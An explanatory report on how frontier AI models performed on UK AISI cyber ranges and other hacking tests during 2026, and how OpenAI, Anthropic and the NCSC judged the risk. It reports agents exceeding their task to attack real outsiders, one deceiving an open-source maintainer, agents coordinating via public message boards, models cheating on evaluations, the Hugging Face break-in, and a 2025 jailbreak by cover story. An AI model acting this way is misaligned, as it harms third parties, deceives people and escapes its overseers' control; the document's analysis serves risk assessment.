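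### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges each have a planted route, a series of weaknesses that the designers arranged so that each leads to the next. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues divide its 32 steps into nine milestones, which include scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

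The first results covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The relationship was roughly

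steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million added about six. The person running the agent needed no special skill to get this improvement, only a larger budget.

The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. But the researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent. The later steps take longer, so a step count overstates how much of the work a partial run has done. AISI has since estimated that the whole range would take a human 20 hours, which suggests that these estimates are rough.

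Models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

### Three runs in ten, then six

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps, out of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
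| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The average number of steps and the number of completed runs can give quite different impressions. Mythos Preview took roughly 220 steps in ten runs, and 96 of those came from the three runs it completed. It was much more likely to finish than Opus 4.6, but its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6. The average helps a tester compare models that never finish, but completion matters more to an attacker who wants the donor list.

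gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 runs, whereas UK AISI later reported 3 of 10. An extra completed run or a corrected score could explain the difference. Either way, GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The institute concluded that a model can improve notably without a new release. The doubled success rate is weak evidence for this on its own. If the two versions were equally good, the nine successes would be split at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

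The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The April version had got stuck on the range's office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Even if the April version also had ten attempts, the difference between three successes and none has a p-value of about 0.21. Both results favor the newer version, so it was probably better, but there were too few runs to show by how much.

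By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, came close to completing it on average. The range was becoming less useful for distinguishing between the best models.

Models soon did well on industrial systems too. In October, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) described tests that the consulting firm Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and reached an industrial control network from a machine at the edge of the system in just over 16 minutes. These results are far better than the early ones on Cooling Tower, but the two tests used different systems and goals, so comparing them does not show how much the models had improved.

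### The July incident and the pause

AISI had already found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A more serious problem arose in late July, while AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

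AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's two came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs must have been among Mythos 5's 43. These rates are hard to generalise because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Sperisen and colleagues had also seen one model save time by building on a different model's progress. When this happens, statistics that assume independent runs no longer apply.

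AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and they had not broken out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

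The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through unusual network traffic. Nobody had been monitoring the agents for this kind of behaviour as they worked. Within an hour of the alert, AISI ended all the runs in the evaluation and isolated the machines. It also stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

The incident changed how AISI designs its ranges. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. The monitoring matters because agents may not follow the rules in their instructions. Other additions include checks that the intended solution works and that the instructions describe the task correctly.

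An agent without internet access cannot harm outsiders or look up answers, but almost every real attacker has that access. The agent's score may therefore understate what it could do, and these changes also make comparisons with earlier runs less certain.

By September, AISI was again publishing results on newer models. On the 28th, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other people install and rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This time the attacks were only in simulations.

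### Zero Energy

In April, AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the best models. On 1 December 2026, it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which took five months to design, build and secure. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design.

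Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in having no planted route. An agent that fails on a planted route has missed something the designers know is there. Zero Energy's designers tried to close every route, so an agent had to find a weakness they had overlooked. They divided the network into separately administered corporate, management and research sections, protected traffic between machines and gave administrators a dedicated workstation. The machines also ran software that automatically looked for signs of an attack.

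Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the agent started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Its instructions contained only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. To prove it had done so, it had to recover a secret belonging to the administrator's account.

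| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test equipment. Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or tokens, or with different instructions.

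These results are much less ambiguous than three successes in ten. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, but they rule out GPT-6.2 Astra having got in only through luck. Zero Energy also separated Astra from Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones. Success rates did not separate the two Astra models, so only time and cost showed that the newer one was better. AISI had expected the range to last, but the top models saturated it the first time it was used.

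The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is based on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The typical run took almost three times as long. Some reports compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. It does not show how long human attackers would need.

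The models' methods may matter more than their speed. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by applying known techniques along the planted route.

### What Zero Energy left out

Several features of the test made it easier or harder than a real attack. The right-hand column is a judgement about the direction of each effect, since nobody has measured how large the effects are.

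| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Developer's cyber safeguards off | Higher than with the public version |
| No security team watching or responding | Higher |
| Error in the network set-up | Higher |
| Some Windows security features off, because they worked poorly in the simulation | Higher |
| No security updates from September 2026 or later | Probably higher |
| No internet access | Probably lower |
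| No human guidance or specially improved agent software | Lower |
| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where their safeguards are on. The results are still relevant if someone bypasses the safeguards, or if a future open-weight model has similar ability.

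The error in the network's configuration is a bigger problem for the test, because it let the agents reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outer machines. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The 12 successes are therefore good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-protected network from inside, but not that it can get in from outside. Real networks also contain mistakes that attackers would exploit, but the results don't show how often the models would have succeeded without this one. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting point outside the network and one inside, which should make this clear.

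The lack of human defenders probably matters most. In a real company, staff might notice an attack during the 15 hours of a typical run and disconnect the affected machines. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access after defenders responded. GPT-6 Astra and Sol scored 52 and 51 per cent on Irregular's short evasion tasks, but the gap between them on Zero Energy was as large as it could be. If skill at evasion had improved as little as Irregular's scores suggest, the gap might be smaller on a range with active defenders, though neither test measured this directly.

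The network's small size could make it easier or harder to attack than a large company's. A large company offers more ways in, such as a forgotten server or a careless employee, but an attacker also has more to search. AISI notes that few organisations now run everything on their own premises. It could not say exactly how much harder Zero Energy was than The Last Ones, and had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

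AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better agent software or a person steering the model might improve them. That is a reasonable description of what the models could do under these conditions, but it would be misleading as a prediction for real companies, where a security team might stop an attack that succeeded every time in the simulation. The NCSC still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments because of the results.

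### An open alternative

AISI's ranges are private, so outsiders cannot rerun its tests. *AgentCyberRange*, released in 2026, is an open set of ranges. It has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines in total. The networks average about 20 machines, roughly as many as The Last Ones.

The benchmark already separates two problems that Zero Energy tested together. One part tests whether an agent can break into a website. The other gives the agent a foothold and tests how far it can spread through the internal network. A model that did badly on the first part and well on the second would be of little use to an attacker who was still outside the network, but dangerous to a company that somebody had already broken into.

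*AgentCyberRange* limits each part to two hours, which makes the test practical to repeat but could keep it from measuring the kind of ability seen in Zero Energy, where even the fastest successful run took more than five hours. Its networks may need less time, so the limit would not necessarily explain a low score. A comparison of the two would need to establish whether the agents got stuck or ran out of time.

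### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time to fix their systems with the best closed models before anyone can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

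The July 2026 estimate put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) shows that the gap depended on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from four months earlier on individual tasks, but on The Last Ones it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on individual tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. DeepSeek's gap on The Last Ones was therefore more than seven months, so the estimate fits GLM-5.2 better.

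AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than separate tasks. The results also do not show whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

Open-weight models were cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would help if the model sometimes succeeded, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

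The estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in spring 2026. In July, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

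The model was still good at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, one of the best closed models of June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Cutting the data may still have had an effect, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how well Kimi would have done without the cut.

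AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed a month later, in November. But anyone could now download a much more capable model than before.

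## How the verdicts changed, from little uplift to critical

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give attackers little help with the technical parts of an attack. By December 2026 it was urging organisations to redo their risk assessments, and OpenAI had given its highest danger rating to one of its own models. Test scores prompted both judgements, but companies and governments had to decide for themselves how much hacking ability was too much.

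### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous hacking ability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

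OpenAI promised not to release a model rated High until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified them. An internal safety group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

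When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it judged that even its best models could not yet pose severe cybersecurity risks without safeguards. That November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* described the model as "very capable" at hacking but below High, and predicted that a model would soon reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was preparing as if every new model might reach that level. Its models' scores on a CTF test had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in three months.

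OpenAI gave the first High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It had studied past attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. It wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" the model was High and was treating it that way as a precaution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out this qualification when he called it "our first model that hits 'high'", Fortune (2026) reported.

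The improvement behind the new rating may have been small. OpenAI's previous coding model had fallen short on consistency, which the company measured with three attempts at each of 34 tasks from *CVE-Bench*. The older model succeeded 87 per cent of the time and the newer one 90 per cent, a difference of about three attempts in 102. The two models scored the same on CTF tasks.

### Astra becomes Critical

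On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said which of the two conditions Astra might meet.

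On 1 September the doubt was gone. "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold," OpenAI wrote.

The published evidence only partly matches the definition. One condition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described full attacks on only one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. The other requires a complete attack given only a goal. Zero Energy came closer to testing that three months later, though nobody was defending the network. The rating still looks reasonable as a precaution, because a company that waited for proof on many critical systems would learn of the danger late. OpenAI may also have unpublished evidence, and it treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

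OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke into another company's systems, and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before announcing the rating, and released the model on 3 September. This is consistent with the framework, under which the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also decides what is adequate, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the framework that August.

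At release, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers, including the US government, access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview on similar grounds in April, offering it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Woodward and Rogoyski recount Anthropic's report that the model, working on its own, had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, restricting one model was unlikely to contain the ability for long. OpenAI already had its own specialised hacking model, and the Chinese company 360 Digital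 Security Group had reported progress on a similar system.

By August OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about slowing down. OpenAI was holding Astra back, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios.

Google DeepMind calls each of its danger thresholds a "critical capability level", so its "critical" does not mean a step above High, as OpenAI's does. Gemini 2.5 stayed below Google's threshold in 2025, but a model below that threshold is not necessarily less dangerous than one that OpenAI rates High, because the two companies set their thresholds at different levels.

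Commercial motives are another reason to be wary of these verdicts. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that warnings about a model's dangers can also serve as publicity for companies that need enormous investment, and Forlini reports that OpenAI counts on selling cyber defence as a major source of revenue. This suspicion is fair but explains only part of what happened, since Astra's rating came with a delay of several weeks and the strongest evidence for its ability came later from AISI, which does not sell models.

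### The NCSC changes its mind

The NCSC's assessment for the period to 2027, published in May 2025, was still a forecast. It said AI tools were "highly likely" to let more states and other groups break into systems. Attackers were already exploiting vulnerabilities within days of disclosure, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten that time further, according to UKAuthority.

On 30 March 2026 the agency could cite measurements showing that, in 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack, for about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski note two reassurances in the same warning, that no public model had finished the attack and that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. The first held for only a few weeks, until Mythos Preview finished AISI's range in April.

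In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

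Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figures. The two statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks could have multiplied from a low base without changing the total much. The attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought good basic security could have prevented nearly all the attacks.

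After Zero Energy, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the main judgements. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that did not meet its recommended standards. It advised patching internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", but warned against taking the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

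### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks offer a check on the tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

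Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale. The details come from Anthropic, including the attribution and the estimate of how much of the work the model did. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 10 to 20 per cent may have been harder than the rest and included the most important decisions. Independent analysts noted that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The coordination of the tools and the number of targets were new. The model's output also exaggerated findings and included some made-up results, so people had to check it.

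No model had finished The Last Ones when this campaign took place. A model's range score when working alone was therefore a poor guide to what it could do for a capable group, because the group could supply the judgement the model lacked and needed to succeed against only a few of its targets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second case, in July 2026, had no human attacker. OpenAI was testing several models on *ExploitGym*, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents obtained login details, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Forlini. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Two OpenAI employees said at a security conference that the agents had also set up a message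 board to share the vulnerabilities they found (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*).

Nobody seriously disputes that the break-in happened, but critics objected to headlines about models "going rogue" because the phrase shifts blame away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Woodward and Rogoyski agree, and think the models followed their instructions to find complex paths through a computer system.

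Blaming poor isolation is right about responsibility but doesn't fully explain the incident. OpenAI later gave models the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of runs instead of solving the task. Astra never went after them. If poor isolation were the full explanation, the two models should have behaved alike. Astra's result needs caution, though, because OpenAI designed the test in response to the incident, and Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in AISI's later simulations.

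The Hugging Face incident was one of several that summer. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). These incidents show that agents can get into real organisations, but they are weaker evidence of exceptional skill, since an ordinary intruder could have used many of the same openings.

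### Do range results carry over to defended networks?

By late 2026 it was hard to argue that the best models could not hack. Whether this ability makes serious harm much more likely depends on three further premises, and people still disagree about all of them.

A model that succeeds on a range might not succeed against a defended network, because ranges leave out the people who might stop an attack. OpenAI made this point about its own range in February, adding that the best route is easier to find in a simulated network because it has fewer distractions than a network people have used. The NCSC has repeatedly found AI-driven attacks noisy, so a security team might well notice them.

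The best reply is that noise helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the network. OpenAI took a week to discover what its own agents had done, and AISI took three days in its July incident. Both are expert organisations, and the agents were running on systems they controlled. A small company with no security team would probably do worse. Many real networks are also less well protected than Zero Energy.

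So the results probably carry over to networks that nobody watches closely, but there is no evidence yet on whether they carry over to networks with an alert team. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable for now, but has warned that future tools may be stealthier.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

One reason for optimism is that large software companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Attackers can't use a flaw as a zero-day if its maker finds and fixes it first. "We're democratizing pentesting and red teaming," the NCSC's Chichester told Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC describe how AI can also help detect attacks and respond to them automatically. Defenders also get the best models first, through programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak.

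Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more than defenders, at least in the short term. An attacker can run an agent and accept its mistakes, but automated defences are not yet mature enough for an organisation to rely on. Woodward and Rogoyski add that models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Attackers can also learn from every patch where a flaw was, as the 2008 research showed.

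Both sides seem to be right about different defenders. Software makers can use AI to find flaws in their own code and release fixes, and they seem to be doing so, given their record numbers of patches. The organisations that run the software have to test and install those fixes, often on old systems, and AI has so far sped up that work much less. The large number of patches may make the next few months more dangerous for them.

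### Do safeguards change the practical risk?

Safeguards change what a user gets from a given model. OpenAI offers vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, according to Axios and OpenAI.

| Model and type of access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
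| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Determined attackers try to trick the model, so it must refuse more than plain requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to get round cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. These figures exclude the filters around the model, which should stop some of the remaining prompts. Four outside companies then tested the whole system and found no broad bypass that left the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI's automated search did find new bypasses that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has acted on them.

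The sceptics' best evidence comes from actual attacks. The spies of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story, and the attackers of autumn 2026 used open models or resold access. Safeguards also hinder defenders. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the break-in, the models refused to help, and the company turned to a Chinese open model.

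Refusals and filters therefore mainly limit hacking abilities that only closed models have, and do little once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects that during 2027 open models will reach the level seen in Zero Energy.
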